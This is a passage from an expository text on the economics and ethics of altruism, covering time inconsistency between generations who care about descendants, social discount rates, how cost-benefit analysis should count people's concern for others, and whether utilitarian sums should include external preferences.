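Bob's weight on a descendant's private utility is the sum of the weights from each route by which it affects his total utility. Carol's private utility affects his total utility only through hers, so its weight is 0.5. Nell's has a weight of 0.2 directly and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 through Carol, for a total of 0.45. For Nell's child, the weight is 0.5 × 0.45 through Carol plus 0.2 × 0.5 through Nell, or 0.325. Starting with his own private utility, Bob's weights are 1, 0.5, 0.45, 0.325, and so on.

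Bob therefore values a unit for Nell 0.9 times as much as a unit for Carol, but Carol values a unit for Nell only half as much as a unit for herself. Suppose Carol could give up 10 units of private utility so that Nell gained 18. Bob would want her to, because Carol's loss would lower his utility by 5 and Nell's gain would raise it by 8.1. Carol would refuse, because she would lose 10 herself and gain only 9 from Nell's benefit.

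Bob and Carol disagree even though they have the same preferences. If Bob could give up 10 units so that Carol gained 18, he would refuse as well. A plan that suits Bob now lets him keep what he has and requires Carol to make sacrifices for Nell. Carol will want to change that plan when her turn comes, even though nothing unexpected has happened. Economists call this time inconsistency.

If Bob tried to bypass Carol by leaving money to Nell in a trust, Carol would reduce her own gifts to Nell. The trust would help Nell only once it was so large that Carol stopped giving.

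Galperti and Strulovici (2017), in *A Theory of Intergenerational Altruism*, prove that this problem is general. They assume that all generations have the same preferences and that each one cares about the total utility of its descendants. The generations agree on every plan if and only if each cares directly about no descendants beyond its own children. They also show that if each generation cares directly about all its descendants, it is more willing to postpone benefits from one future generation to the next than from itself to its children. This holds for all such preferences, including those that can't be written as a weighted sum.

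Galperti and Strulovici argue that inconsistency between generations should therefore be the norm, since most grandparents care about their grandchildren directly. But the result assumes that Carol has the same preferences as Bob. If Carol cared more about Nell than Bob cares about Carol, and valued a unit for Nell at 0.9 of a unit for herself, she and Bob would agree about the 10 and the 18. Galperti and Strulovici defend the assumption as a natural starting point, because Bob can't know what people born long after his death will want and may use his own preferences as a guess.

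### From one set of weights to the other

Debraj Ray wrote in 1987 that translating preferences over descendants' total utilities into preferences over their consumption looked hard, especially when the line of descendants never ends. Sáez-Martí and Weibull (2002), in *Discounting and Future Selves*, solve the problem for fixed weights. Their formula extends the calculation for Nell and her child to any number of generations. We can also reverse it to recover someone's weights on total utility from their weights on private utility. In the table, each list of weights runs from child to grandchild to great-grandchild.

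| What Bob cares about | Weights on total utility | Weights on private utility | Nell relative to Carol, for Bob | Nell relative to Carol, for Carol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| His child's total utility | 0.5, 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| His child's and grandchild's total utility | 0.5, 0.2, 0 | 0.5, 0.45, 0.325 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Every descendant's total utility | 0.4, 0.16, 0.064 | 0.4, 0.32, 0.256 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
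| His child's private utility | 0.5, −0.25, 0.125 | 0.5, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

In the last row, Bob cares how well Carol does but not how well her daughter Nell does. His weight on Nell's total utility is negative, for the same reason that the Alice who bought beer had a negative weight on Carol's. Bob and Carol disagree here too, but now he thinks she gives Nell too much.

The weights in the third row follow a pattern that Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak described in 1968, in which the weights on each generation's private utility run 1, βδ, βδ², βδ³ and so on. The factor β, which is below one, lowers the weight on all descendants by the same proportion relative to the present generation. In the third row β is 0.5 and δ is 0.8. Economists later used the same weights for individuals who mean to start saving next month and never do. Sáez-Martí and Weibull also model individuals, with a person's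 future selves taking the place of Bob's descendants.

Phelps and Pollak thought of these generations as imperfectly altruistic, and of Barro's kind, with β equal to one, as perfectly altruistic. Galperti and Strulovici reverse this. If the weight on the total utility of generation t is γαᵗ, the weights on private utility take Phelps and Pollak's form, with

β = γ/(1 + γ) and δ = α(1 + γ)

The third row has γ = 1 and α = 0.4. If we raise γ and lower α so that the child's weight, γα, stays the same, direct concern for anyone beyond the child fades and β rises towards one. A β of one therefore describes a grandfather who cares about his granddaughter only because his daughter does, which makes "perfect" an odd word for it. But β also measures how much Bob favours himself compared with how he wants Carol to behave, and in that sense a low β is still a defect.

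Direct concern for later descendants can make them count for more than nearer ones. If Bob's weights on the total utility of Carol and Nell are 0.6 and 0.36, his weight on Nell's private utility is 0.72, with 0.36 from his direct concern for her and 0.36 through his concern for Carol. He gives Carol's private utility only 0.6. In another case, Sáez-Martí and Weibull connect the weights with genetics. A child shares half of a parent's genes, a grandchild a quarter and a great-grandchild an eighth. If Bob weights their total utilities in these proportions, his weight on private utility is one half for every descendant, however remote. He discounts his children's private utility relative to his own but doesn't discount later generations any further. If the family never ends and never gets poorer, his total utility has no finite value.

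With fixed weights, Bob's trade-off between himself and Carol doesn't depend on what happens to Nell. Galperti and Strulovici also allow concern for descendants to weaken as they become better off. Suppose Bob learns that a drought will impoverish Nell's children. This will make Carol and Nell unhappy, lowering their total utility, so another unit of utility for either of them now matters more to Bob. He becomes more willing to make sacrifices for all his descendants. Galperti and Strulovici show that fixed weights of Phelps and Pollak's kind are the only case of their additive model without such effects.

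### A bargain that nobody can enforce

Time inconsistency can leave every generation worse off than necessary. Suppose Bob can also give up 10 units of private utility so that Carol gains 18. With weights of 0.5 and 0.2 on total utility, neither he nor Carol will make the sacrifice alone. If both did, Bob would lose 10 units of private utility, Carol would gain a net 8, and Nell would gain 18. Bob's total utility would rise by −10 + 0.5 × 8 + 0.45 × 18 = 2.1, Carol's by 17, and Nell's by 18.

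The bargain would be a Pareto improvement in total utility, but Carol will not keep her side of it, because once she has Bob's 18 she faces the same choice as before. Bob foresees this and gives her nothing. David Pearce showed that plans that every generation is willing to carry out can be inefficient in this way even when nobody is a paternalist. In Barro's family the bargain doesn't arise, because Bob's weight on Nell's private utility is only 0.25 and his total utility would fall by 1.5.

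People often treat time inconsistency as irrational and as a reason for the government to step in. Galperti and Strulovici think their results weaken that case, since the inconsistency here comes from caring about one's grandchildren. They seem right about rationality, because Carol isn't making a mistake when she declines to give Nell what Bob would like her to. But the unenforceable bargain is a reason to intervene even if everyone is rational. A law that made each generation save a little more could benefit all of them, if later generations didn't repeal it.

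### Children who care about their parents

Children usually care about their parents as well, which brings back the loops. Kimball studied this two-sided altruism in 1987, as did Hori and Kanaya, and Bergstrom extended their theory. By Bergstrom's matrix test, an endless family has a sensible solution if the weights each person gives to their child's and parent's total utility add up to less than one. Suppose everyone gives a weight of 0.5 to their child and 0.3 to their parent, and every generation has a private utility of 10. Each total utility is then 10/(1 − 0.8) = 50. If the weights add up to more than one, the same formula gives a negative number, as it did for the overdevoted couple.

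Generations can care somewhat more about each other if the family has a limited number of them. With weights of 0.6 in both directions, a family of four generations is coherent but a family of five is not. Each generation cares directly only about its neighbours, so the incoherence comes from the length of the chain.

Love for one's parents doesn't by itself make the generations disagree about the future. In the endless family with weights of 0.5 and 0.3, Bob values a unit of Carol's private utility at 0.61 of a unit of his own and a unit of Nell's at 0.38. His rate between the two of them is 0.61, and so is Carol's. Once the past is settled, anything that happens after Carol's time can affect Bob only through her total utility, so he ranks the possibilities as she does. (The figure is higher than 0.5 because Nell is pleased when her mother does well, and that pleases Carol.)

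While Bob is still alive, he may want to spend money on his old age, and Carol values his spending less than he does. *Future-biased intergenerational altruism* (Gonzalez, Lazkano and Smulders, 2017) studies overlapping generations who care about the well-being of both their parents and their children. Such people become less patient about trade-offs further in the future, which is the opposite of what happens when Bob cares directly about Nell. A government that represents the living can therefore come into conflict with its successors. A pay-as-you-go pension, in which workers pay for the retired, would have made no difference in Barro's family, but the paper shows that this government may have a reason to set one up and that later governments may have a reason to keep it.

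### What rate should a planner use?

A government that builds a dam or limits carbon emissions has to compare costs now with benefits to people not yet born. At a discount rate of 1.5% a year, a million dollars of damage in a hundred years counts as about $226,000 today. At 6%, it counts as about $2,900. According to a Cato Institute article from the winter of 2025–26, the official American estimate of the harm from a ton of carbon dioxide fell to $7 or less in Donald Trump's first term and rose to $190 under Joe Biden. The article attributes much of the change to different discount rates.

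These rates apply to money, which we discount partly because people in the future will probably be richer and need an extra dollar less. The weights in this section apply to private utility, so they concern the other part of the rate, which reflects how much we care about people based on when they live.

A planner could use the living generation's own weights, so if parents have a δ of 0.5, the next generation gets a weight of 0.5. This counts children only through their parents. A planner who also counts descendants directly could maximise the parent's total utility plus 0.2 times the child's, 0.14 times the grandchild's, 0.098 times the great-grandchild's and so on, with each added weight 0.7 times the one before. The child's private utility then has a weight of 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7. The grandchild's has a weight of 0.25 through the parent, 0.1 through the child and 0.14 directly, which makes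 0.49. The planner's weights on private utility are 1, 0.7, 0.49, 0.343 and so on, a constant discount factor of 0.7, compared with 0.5 for the parents.

Any positive direct weight on later generations makes the planner more patient than the parents, and *Inequality and Social Discounting* (Farhi and Werning, 2007) shows that this can change the long-run distribution of consumption. In the paper's model, people's needs vary in ways that only they can observe. To stop everyone from claiming to be in need, the planner has to give less later to people who claim more now, and the most efficient way to do this is to spread the loss over all their descendants. If the planner cares only about the first generation, inequality grows without limit and everyone's consumption eventually falls towards zero. With even a small direct concern for later generations, families recover from bad luck over time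 and nobody stays trapped in misery. An earlier version, *Inequality, Social Discounting and Estate Taxation* (Farhi and Werning, 2005), derives from this a progressive estate tax, under which fortunate parents face higher marginal rates on their bequests.

Direct weights can also solve the problem of time inconsistency, at least for a planner. In the third row of the table, Bob's weights on private utility are 1, 0.4, 0.32 and 0.256, and Carol will not follow his plan. Galperti and Strulovici consider a planner who adds up the total utilities of all generations with weights of 1, 0.4, 0.16, 0.064 and so on. The resulting weights on private utility are 1, 0.8, 0.64 and 0.512. They fall at a constant rate, so the planner will never want to revise the plan. The planner's discount factor of 0.8 is also the one Bob applies from one generation of his descendants to the next.

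People who are alive at the same time may also have different discount factors. Suppose half of them have a δ of 0.5 and the other half a δ of 0.9. Averaging their weights gives 1, 0.7, 0.53 and 0.427. The ratio of each weight to the one before rises from 0.7 to 0.76 to 0.81, so a planner who follows the average will later want to change the plan, even though every citizen is consistent. Giving later generations direct weights can restore a constant factor, but that factor must be at least 0.9. If it were lower, the planner's weights on remote generations would fall faster than those of the patient citizens, which is incompatible with putting any positive weight on those citizens' total utility.

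A low social discount rate also affects how a government should treat people alive today. If savings earn 6% a year, a 20-year-old who is saving some of her money values $1 now as much as $33 at 80. A government that respects her choices and discounts at 1.5% a year values $33 for an 80-year-old in sixty years as much as $13.50 for an 80-year-old today. It should therefore be willing to take $13 from an 80-year-old to give a 20-year-old $1. People who find that unacceptable have to either give up the low rate or accept that the government should sometimes overrule people's own choices.

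### Is the planner counting children twice?

The planner gives Carol's private utility a weight of 0.7, of which 0.5 comes from her father's concern for her and 0.2 from her own claim. This looks like double counting. An orphan of Carol's age whom nobody cared about would get only 0.2, and it is hard to see why a government should do less for her for that reason.

Removing the direct weight makes this worse, since the orphan would then get no weight. The alternative is to remove the parents' concern and count each person's private utility once. But then the parents' δ no longer enters the calculation, and the planner has to choose the weights on some other basis. Keeping the original direct weights would give Carol 0.2, less than her own father gives her. If the planner counts everyone equally regardless of when they live, every weight is 1, and the planner discounts private utility even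 less than Farhi and Werning's planner does. So the objection to double counting doesn't support a planner who simply adopts the parents' rate.

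## Does a cost-benefit analysis count altruism twice?

A cost-benefit analysis can count altruism twice, though the usual mistake is to include it in only the costs or only the benefits. The analysis compares a project's costs and benefits in money. Economists measure the benefits by willingness to pay, the most that each person would give up to have the project. People who care about each other are also willing to pay something for each other's benefits, and the analyst has to decide whether to include that amount.

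Bergstrom (2004), in *Benefit-Cost in a Benevolent Society*, illustrates the problem with the example of Alice and Bob, who live together but keep separate budgets. For an extra $250 a month, they could rent a larger flat with a study for Alice and a lounge for Bob. Each would pay $100 for their own room and, because they like each other to be happy, $50 for the other's. These four amounts add up to $300, so an analyst who counts them all will recommend the larger flat.

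Suppose they take it and split the extra rent equally. Alice's total utility, measured in dollars, changes as follows, and Bob's changes in the same way:

| | Alice's own | Bob's, at half weight | Alice's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra room | +100 | +50 | +150 |
| Extra rent | −125 | −62.50 | −187.50 |
| Net change | −25 | −12.50 | −37.50 |

Both end up worse off. The analyst's $300 includes Alice's pleasure at Bob's lounge, but the cost of $250 leaves out her regret that he has to pay for it. With sympathy on both sides, the benefits are $300 and the costs are $375. With no sympathy at all, they are $200 and $250. Altruism multiplies both sides by 1.5, so the flat costs too much either way. Splitting the rent differently doesn't help, because the changes in their total utilities add up to −75 however they divide it. (An appendix to Bergstrom's paper puts the break-even rent at $100, but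 the utility functions given there imply $200.)

### When everyone can gain

A person's private value for a project is what they would pay for its effect on themselves alone. A project passes the private-values test if these values add up to more than the cost. The larger flat fails at $250 but would pass at $180. Alice and Bob could then pay $90 each, which would raise each person's private utility by 10 and total utility by 15.

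The same reasoning works for any project that passes. If we charge each person slightly less than their private value, we can cover the cost and still raise everyone's private utility. Bergstrom assumes that people are pure altruists, whose total utility rises with their own private utility and never falls when someone else's rises. Everyone therefore prefers to have the project. Under reasonable conditions, the result also holds for people who care about each other's total utility, because we can rewrite their preferences using only private utilities.

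Passing the test shows that a suitable way of sharing the cost exists, but the people in charge may not choose it. If Bob had to pay the whole $180, he would lose 80 in private utility and gain only 50 from Alice's pleasure. Bergstrom therefore treats the test as a first step, followed by a study of who would pay. John Hicks, who helped found this way of judging projects in 1939, complained that economic progress had "accumulated a roll of victims" because reformers had seldom compensated the losers.

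### Good projects that fail

Some projects fail the private-values test even though everyone could gain from them. One reason is that altruists may want to share what they have anyway. When Alice had five loaves and Bob had one, both preferred that she give him a loaf. Suppose she can do so only as part of a useless project that uses up another quarter of a loaf of her bread. Her total utility still rises from 1.61 to 1.67, and his from 0.80 to 1.35, because the gift more than makes up for the waste.

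To exclude such cases, Bergstrom considers only starting points from which no transfer alone would please everyone. Four loaves for Alice and two for Bob is such a point. But large projects can still fail the test when they should pass.

Suppose ten street lamps outside Bob's house would cost 1.5 loaves and would do him as much good as tripling his bread. Alice never goes there after dark, so the lamps' private value to her is zero. Bob would pay at most 1.33 loaves, because two thirds of a loaf with the lamps is as good for him as two loaves without them. The lamps fail the test because their combined private value is less than their cost. But if Alice pays one loaf and Bob pays half a loaf, her total utility rises from 1.73 to 1.85 and his from 1.39 to 2.05. Bob can't pay for the lamps alone without going hungry, and each loaf he gives up matters more to him than the last. Alice has more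 bread, and she would rather pay part of the cost than leave him without the lamps.

This advantage disappears for small projects. If the town can buy one lamp at a time for 0.15 loaves, and each lamp adds the same amount to Bob's private utility, he would pay 0.21 loaves for the first lamp. Because this is more than the lamp's price, private values correctly favour more lighting.

Bergstrom proves a general version of this, assuming that people prefer mixtures to extremes and that each further unit of a public good costs at least as much as the one before. If people's private values for a small increase in the good add up to less than the increase costs, then no increase, large or small, can please everyone.

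The proof starts with the reverse change, a small cut in the public good. The cut would save more than enough money to compensate everyone for it, so it could please everyone. Now suppose some increase could please everyone too. We could combine the cut and the increase in proportions that leave the amount of the public good unchanged. Because people like mixtures, the combination would also please everyone. But it would only move private goods between people, and we assumed that no such transfer could please everyone.

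### Are altruistic values legitimate?

A survey by Viscusi, Magat and Forrest shows how much a cost-benefit analysis can depend on which values the analyst counts. They asked people in Greensboro, North Carolina, what they would pay for a product that reduced a risk to themselves, and for an advertising campaign that reduced the same risk for a larger population. On average, people would pay about five times as much to protect everyone in the state as to protect themselves alone, and about six times as much to protect everyone in the country.

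Someone who would pay $10 for their own safety would thus pay about $50 for the state's. A campaign that cost $30 per person would fail on private values but pass easily if analysts used the larger figure. People might not pay that much, though. The rest of the United States has far more people than North Carolina, yet including them would add only about $10. The respondents evidently weren't adding up an equal concern for each person, and some may have been thinking of the warm glow of supporting a good cause.

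Paul Milgrom argued that analysts should leave out altruistic values and add up only private ones. Several environmental economists who discussed the paper with him found this hard to accept, and Michael Hanemann objected that an altruistic reason for valuing something is as legitimate as any other. That seems right, but it doesn't justify the analyst's recommendation of the flat. If Alice's pleasure in Bob's lounge is legitimate, so is her regret about his rent, and a pure altruist who counts both will agree with Milgrom about the flat. Hanemann's objection is stronger when people care about some parts of each other's lives more than others.

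Michael Jones-Lee studied safety-focused altruists, paternalists who care about other people's safety but not about their money. In the flat example, Alice is this kind of altruist if she wants Bob to have a lounge but doesn't mind what he pays for it. If Bob feels the same about her study, each gains 100 + 50 − 125 = 25 from moving, so the larger flat is worth taking at $250.

The answer therefore depends on how much each cares about the other's room compared with the other's money:

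| What each cares about | Weight on the other's room | Weight on the other's money | Extra rent at which they break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only themselves | 0 | 0 | $200 |
| The other's private utility | ½ | ½ | $200 |
| The other's room more than their money | ½ | ¼ | $240 |
| The other's room only | ½ | 0 | $300 |
| The other's money only | 0 | ½ | $133 |

Jones-Lee concluded that analysts should count the full value people put on others' safety only if safety is all they care about in others. If they also care about others' money, but less, the right figure lies between the private value and the full value, as in the third row. The last row shows that private values can also be too high. At an extra rent of $150, the flat would pass the private-values test, but each person would lose 12.50 in total utility, because they would mind each other's expense and take no pleasure in each other's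 room.

### How safety-focused are people?

Jones-Lee estimated in 1992 that including people's concern for others' safety would raise the value of a statistical life by 10% to 40%. This value is the usual measure of what people will pay for small reductions in the risk of death. If 100,000 people would each pay $107 to lower their own risk of dying by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay $10.7 million to prevent one expected death. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2024) recommends this figure, in 2022 dollars, in its *Guidelines for Preparing Economic Analyses*. It combines 26 estimates, 21 of them from the extra pay that workers receive for dangerous jobs. That pay reflects what workers want for risks to themselves, so it leaves out altruism. Jones-Lee's adjustment would raise the figure to between $11.8 million and $15 million.

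In *The Value of Human Life*, Brady (2008) argues for such an increase. One piece of evidence is a survey of 700 households by Jorge Araña and Carmelo León. Some people said what they would pay for a flu vaccine, and others said what they would pay for a policy that reduced everyone's risk of flu by the same amount. People offered 14% to 24% more for the policy. To show that people's concern for others is about health and not welfare in general, Brady points to the donors who sent a smoker nicotine patches instead of cash. Brady also notes that less than 10% of American aid to families in 2002 came as cash, while most of the rest paid for things like food, housing and medical care.

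The aid figures are weak evidence, since voters may prefer aid in kind because they worry about fraud. The survey evidence is mixed. Brady cites a review of 96 estimates, which found that people would pay less for public reductions in risk than for private ones. Brady suggests that respondents may have overlooked their own share of a public benefit, or understated its value in the hope that others would pay.

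Pure altruism could also produce this result. Suppose Alice expects Bob to pay $125 for a lounge worth only $100 to him. His loss of 25 lowers her total utility by 12.50, so she will pay at most $87.50 for a flat in which she values her own room at $100. A low answer in such a survey may mean that people think the project is a bad deal for others, so it doesn't show that they are selfish.

### Changing the question

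Analysts often have to rely on surveys, because nobody buys street lighting or clean air individually. If an analyst asks Alice what she would pay for the larger flat, she may say $150 without thinking about Bob's rent. Johansson (1992), in *Altruism in cost-benefit analysis*, proposed rules for different kinds of altruism and recommendations for such surveys. The best-known recommendation is to ask people what they would pay if everyone else had to pay exactly their own private value.

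If Bob pays $100 for a lounge that is worth $100 to him, he is no better or worse off, so a purely altruistic Alice answers $100. If she cares about his having a lounge but not about his money, she answers $150. *Valuing Mortality Risk Reductions for Environmental Policy*, a draft EPA white paper of December 2010, describes this as a way to include paternalistic altruism and exclude pure altruism. The method is exact in these two cases, but the total is slightly too high when Alice's preferences fall between them. With a weight of ½ on Bob's room and ¼ on his money, she would answer $125. If Bob also answered $125, the total would be $250, although they would break even at $240. The total is too high because the question assumes that Bob pays only $100, when he would really have to pay more.

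Bergstrom suggests asking people to ignore any benefits or costs to others. This gives Alice's private value directly, but it may be hard to do for a wild animal she never expects to see. One typical survey asked what a household would pay for a program that increased the number of whooping cranes by 10%. Respondents might assume that the increase depends on their contribution alone, or that they and people like them would all be taxed for it. Bergstrom expects altruists to give a much larger figure in the first case, and argues that analysts need the figure from the second. When researchers in a similar wildlife study went back to ask people why they would pay, about 40% said they wanted to do their fair share, which is hard to interpret as the value of an animal.

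A more recent proposal is to ask people what they would pay if they didn't know who they would be and had an equal chance of being anyone. Beeson, Chilton and colleagues (2025), in *Citizen Preferences and BCA*, compare the answers given behind this veil of ignorance with the answers people would give as themselves, allowing for everyone's benefits and taxes.

In one example from Beeson and colleagues, three people have incomes of £2,000, £3,000 and £5,000, and each gives each of the others a weight of 0.2. A project is worth £300 to the poorest, £200 to the next and £100 to the richest, and a tax in proportion to income pays for it. Answering as themselves, they would pay £200, £191 and £167, or £558 in all, although the project is worth up to £600. The total is too low because the richest person pays half of the tax, so that person's low valuation has the most influence. Beeson and colleagues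 call this "one pound, one vote". Behind the veil, each would pay £200, or £600 in all.

The three people's private values also add up to £600, so the veil makes no difference here. The veil helps when people care about some things more than others. In the third row of the table for the flat, Alice and Bob would each answer $120 behind the veil, which gives the correct total of $240. But Beeson and colleagues assume that everyone has the same concern for others and that a pound matters as much to a rich person as to a poor one. They also judge projects by adding up total utilities, which is open to dispute. Respondents also have the strange task of saying what they would pay without knowing how much money they have.

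### What official guidance says

In its 2000 guidelines, the EPA told analysts to leave altruism out if people respect their neighbours' preferences and the neighbours have to help pay. It allowed them to count altruism if it is paternalistic or if the neighbours don't pay, as with a project that benefits future generations at the expense of the present one.

The second exception can mislead an analyst who adds everyone's values together. Suppose Alice alone pays $120 for Bob's lounge, which is worth $100 to him and $50 to her. The total of $150 makes the lounge seem worth having, but Alice loses $70. If Bob can't pay her back, just as people not yet born can't, she gains only if the lounge costs less than $50.

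The EPA's white paper also discusses a challenge to the general rule from Nicholas Flores, who showed in 2002 that the private-values test can reject large projects from which everyone could gain, and concluded that analysts can't ignore who pays. The EPA still held that private values are the right basis for most decisions, particularly those about small changes in environmental quality. It wanted to add paternalistic values, but didn't know of any survey that had separated them from the rest.

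In the EPA Science Advisory Board's *Review of Valuing Mortality Risk Reductions for Environmental Policy* (2011), a committee that included Flores agreed that analysts should count paternalistic altruism but need not count pure altruism. It also thought they should count preferences about who receives the benefits and who bears the costs. But because nobody could measure the two kinds of altruism separately, and there was little evidence that either had much effect, the committee recommended using estimates for public and private risks without distinguishing between them. This is practical, but the resulting figure may contain unknown amounts of both kinds of altruism.

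The EPA's 2024 guidelines keep a single value of a statistical life for everyone. They list altruism among the factors analysts should consider when discussing the limits of that value or testing how much their results depend on it. In a chapter on measuring benefits, the EPA (2024) also warns against double counting, but its example is counting the same illness as both a heart attack and an emergency room visit.

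These questions no longer affect the result for some of the most important rules. *Counting the Benefits of Clean Air Regulations* (Milford 2026) describes how the EPA has stopped putting a money value on the health benefits of reducing ozone and fine particles in the air, and now only lists some of the effects. The agency argued that its earlier figures had given the public a false sense of precision. Its own 2024 guidelines point out that an unquantified benefit effectively has a weight of zero in the total. What people would pay for cleaner air therefore doesn't enter the total, whether they want it for themselves or for someone else.

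## When welfare is added up, should concern for others count?

If a planner adds up people's total utilities instead of what they would pay, whoever has the most friends gets extra weight. Suppose that on a street of ten people, nine give a weight of 0.2 to the private utility of the tenth, Grace, and no one cares about any other neighbor. Grace's private utility counts once in her own total and 0.2 times in each of the other nine, so its weight in the sum is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, while everyone else's is 1.

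The planner would therefore take 2.7 units from one of Grace's friends to give Grace one unit, although the friend would willingly give up at most 0.2. Grace's gain of 1 and the other eight friends' combined gain of 1.6 outweigh the friend's net loss of 2.5.

Concern distorts the planner's ranking only if some people receive more of it than others. If each of the ten gives every other person a weight of 0.2, everyone counts for 2.8, and the planner ranks outcomes as if nobody cared about anyone. It doesn't matter who does the caring, so the ranking is also unchanged if the ten stand in a circle and each gives a weight of 0.2 only to the person on the left. Everyone then counts for 1.2.

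If people care about one another's total utility, anyone a popular person loves also gets extra weight. Suppose Grace gives her son's utility a weight of 0.5, and her nine friends each give her total utility a weight of 0.2. Her son's weight in the sum is then 1 + 0.5 + 9 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 2.4, although only Grace cares about him directly. An orphan nobody cares about would have a weight of 1.

### The case for leaving concern out

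The argument for adding up only private utilities has three premises:

1. Everyone's private utility should have the same weight.
2. A sum of private utilities already gives Grace's its full weight.
3. A friend's wish that Grace should do well concerns Grace's life and doesn't make the friend's own life go better.

It follows that adding the friend's wish to the sum gives Grace more than her equal share.

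The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin defended equal weight in a 1976 essay in The New York Review of Books on whether law schools may favour minority applicants. Dworkin calls a preference for one's own enjoyment of goods or opportunities personal, and a preference about what other people get external. In one of his examples, people who never swim want their town to build a pool instead of a theatre because they admire athletes. Suppose 40 people want to use the pool and 50 want to use the theatre, all equally strongly. If 20 admirers join the swimmers, the pool wins by 60 to 50, and the theatregoers lose because fewer people admire them. Dworkin calls this a form of double counting, and thinks it corrupts the main attraction of utilitarianism, that it seems to treat people as equals. For the same reason, he would ignore a healthy racist's wish that scarce medicine should go to white patients.

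In *Utility, informed preference, or happiness*, Ng (1999) illustrates multiple counting with a society of two people, here called Alice and Bob. Bob is selfish, and Alice gives his private utility a weight of ½.

| | Bob's private utility | Alice's private utility | Alice's total utility | Sum of private utilities | Sum of total utilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome X | 2 | 7 | 8 | **9** | 10 |
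| Outcome Y | 6 | 2 | 5 | 8 | **11** |

Y has the higher sum of total utilities, but Alice prefers X even after taking Bob into account. A planner who chose Y would therefore be using her concern for Bob to justify an outcome that she thinks is worse. X is also better by any standard that ignores who is who, because the better-off person has 7 in X and 6 in Y, while the other has 2 in both.

Ng uses the example of parents to answer a possible objection, that Bob should count for 1.5 because Alice cares about him and he doesn't care about her. The law steps in when parents badly neglect their children, and its aim should be to give the children's welfare as much weight as the parents' own. Giving it more would overcorrect for the neglect.

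### Feelings and wishes

Ng counts some kinds of concern but not others, using a distinction similar to Sen's between sympathy and commitment. If Bob's misfortune makes Alice unhappy, her unhappiness counts like any other. But if she would help him even when helping left her less happy overall, she has what Ng calls a pure concern for him, and the planner should ignore it. Private utility should include only how her concern makes her feel, as with warm glow.

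Several economists told Ng that pure concern can't exist, because Alice must expect to be happier if she chooses to help. Ng replies with a thought experiment in which the Devil gives you two seconds to press one of two buttons. The first gives you 1,000 trillion units of happiness and sends everyone else to hell. The second gives you 999 trillion and makes everyone else very happy too. Either way, you immediately forget the present world, so you feel neither guilt nor pride. Ng thinks most people would press the second button. The case is far-fetched, but a parent who saves money for children to spend after the parent's death makes a similar choice.

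In another of Ng's examples, two people draw lots to decide which of them will die. One has no close friends, and the other has many relatives who would grieve. Most people would hope the second survives, and Ng thinks they are right. The relatives' grief is a further harm, so including it doesn't count the death twice.

Ng's rule therefore doesn't always stop Grace from counting for 2.8. If each of her nine friends becomes 0.2 units happier when she gains a unit, giving her that unit creates 2.8 units of happiness in total. Dworkin would still object, because his complaint about the pool covers the pleasure people take in someone else's swimming, and he thinks a person's prospects should not depend on how much others like him. But this objection is about fairness and applies even if nothing is counted twice. Adding up happiness always favours people whose gains produce more of it, including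 those who enjoy things more, and it is hard to see why affection should be the one source to leave out.

### Why malice needs a different reason

Suppose the nine neighbours dislike Grace and each gives her a weight of −0.2. Her private utility then has a weight of 1 − 1.8 = −0.8 in the sum of total utilities, so the planner would spend money to make her worse off.

In *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, Harsanyi excludes sadism, envy, resentment and malice from the sum. In his version of utilitarianism, our obligations to other people rest on general goodwill, and no amount of goodwill towards one person can oblige us to help him hurt another. The hostile part of his personality therefore "has no claim for a hearing".

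This can't be a reason to exclude goodwill, since the obligations rest on goodwill. Yet Harsanyi's later paper, *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, excludes all external preferences from the social sum, though not necessarily from each person's own utility function. Ng presumes that Harsanyi excluded them to avoid multiple counting.

Multiple counting is a good reason to ignore pure goodwill, and it also covers ill will that involves no feeling. It doesn't cover a neighbour who really suffers when Grace does well. The table shows how much a unit of private utility for Grace counts under each rule:

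| Rule | Neighbours enjoy her success | Neighbours wish her well but feel nothing | Neighbours wish her ill but feel nothing | Neighbours suffer from her success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add up total utilities | 2.8 | 2.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Exclude only malice (Harsanyi at first) | 2.8 | 2.8 | 1 | 1 |
| Exclude all external preferences (Dworkin, Harsanyi later) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Count feelings but not wishes (Ng) | 2.8 | 1 | 1 | −0.8 |

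The last figure in Ng's row is hard to accept. Ng accepts that planners may have to ignore some genuine feelings about other people because counting those feelings would be difficult or have bad side effects. A utilitarian who wants to ignore the neighbours' resentment in principle needs a moral reason like Harsanyi's.

### What altruists lose

Leaving out concern for others seems to ignore what altruists want most. If a mother cares more about her daughter's recovery than about anything in her own life, the planner counts only her weaker preferences, while counting all of a selfish man's.

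The usual answer is that the sum already includes the daughter's recovery, as part of her private utility. Someone who cares about everybody as much as about herself loses nothing when her concern for others is left out, because her total utility is the sum of everyone's private utilities. A planner who maximises that sum does what she would do.

This answer works only if the people she cares about are in the sum. If a government adds up only its own citizens' welfare and leaves out their concern for foreigners and animals, then foreigners and animals count for nothing. Ng's argument allows for this, since it excludes only concern for those whose welfare the planner already counts in full.

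The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected that Dworkin's examples involve no double counting, because a swimmer's wish to swim and an admirer's wish that he should are preferences held by different people. Hart argued that ignoring the second preference fails to treat the admirer as an equal. Dworkin replied that this might be true of votes, because someone who votes for Sarah's success instead of her own has used up her vote. Preferences aren't used up in this way. For example, each of Grace's friends keeps a weight of 1 on her own private utility and adds 0.2 for Grace.

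We can make preferences more like votes by requiring the weights in each person's total utility to add up to one. Each friend then counts for 0.83 and Grace for 2.5, so she still has three times the weight of anyone else. Her friends may be entitled to give her some of their say in a decision, but this doesn't make the benefit to her any larger.

### Drawing the line

Dworkin admits that personal and external preferences are sometimes impossible to separate. A white student's preference for white classmates may sound like a personal preference about company, but he may have it only because he holds black people in contempt. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, treats personal preferences based on external ones as a separate problem. According to BLTC Research's *Preference*, other critics have doubted that a clear line separates the two kinds.

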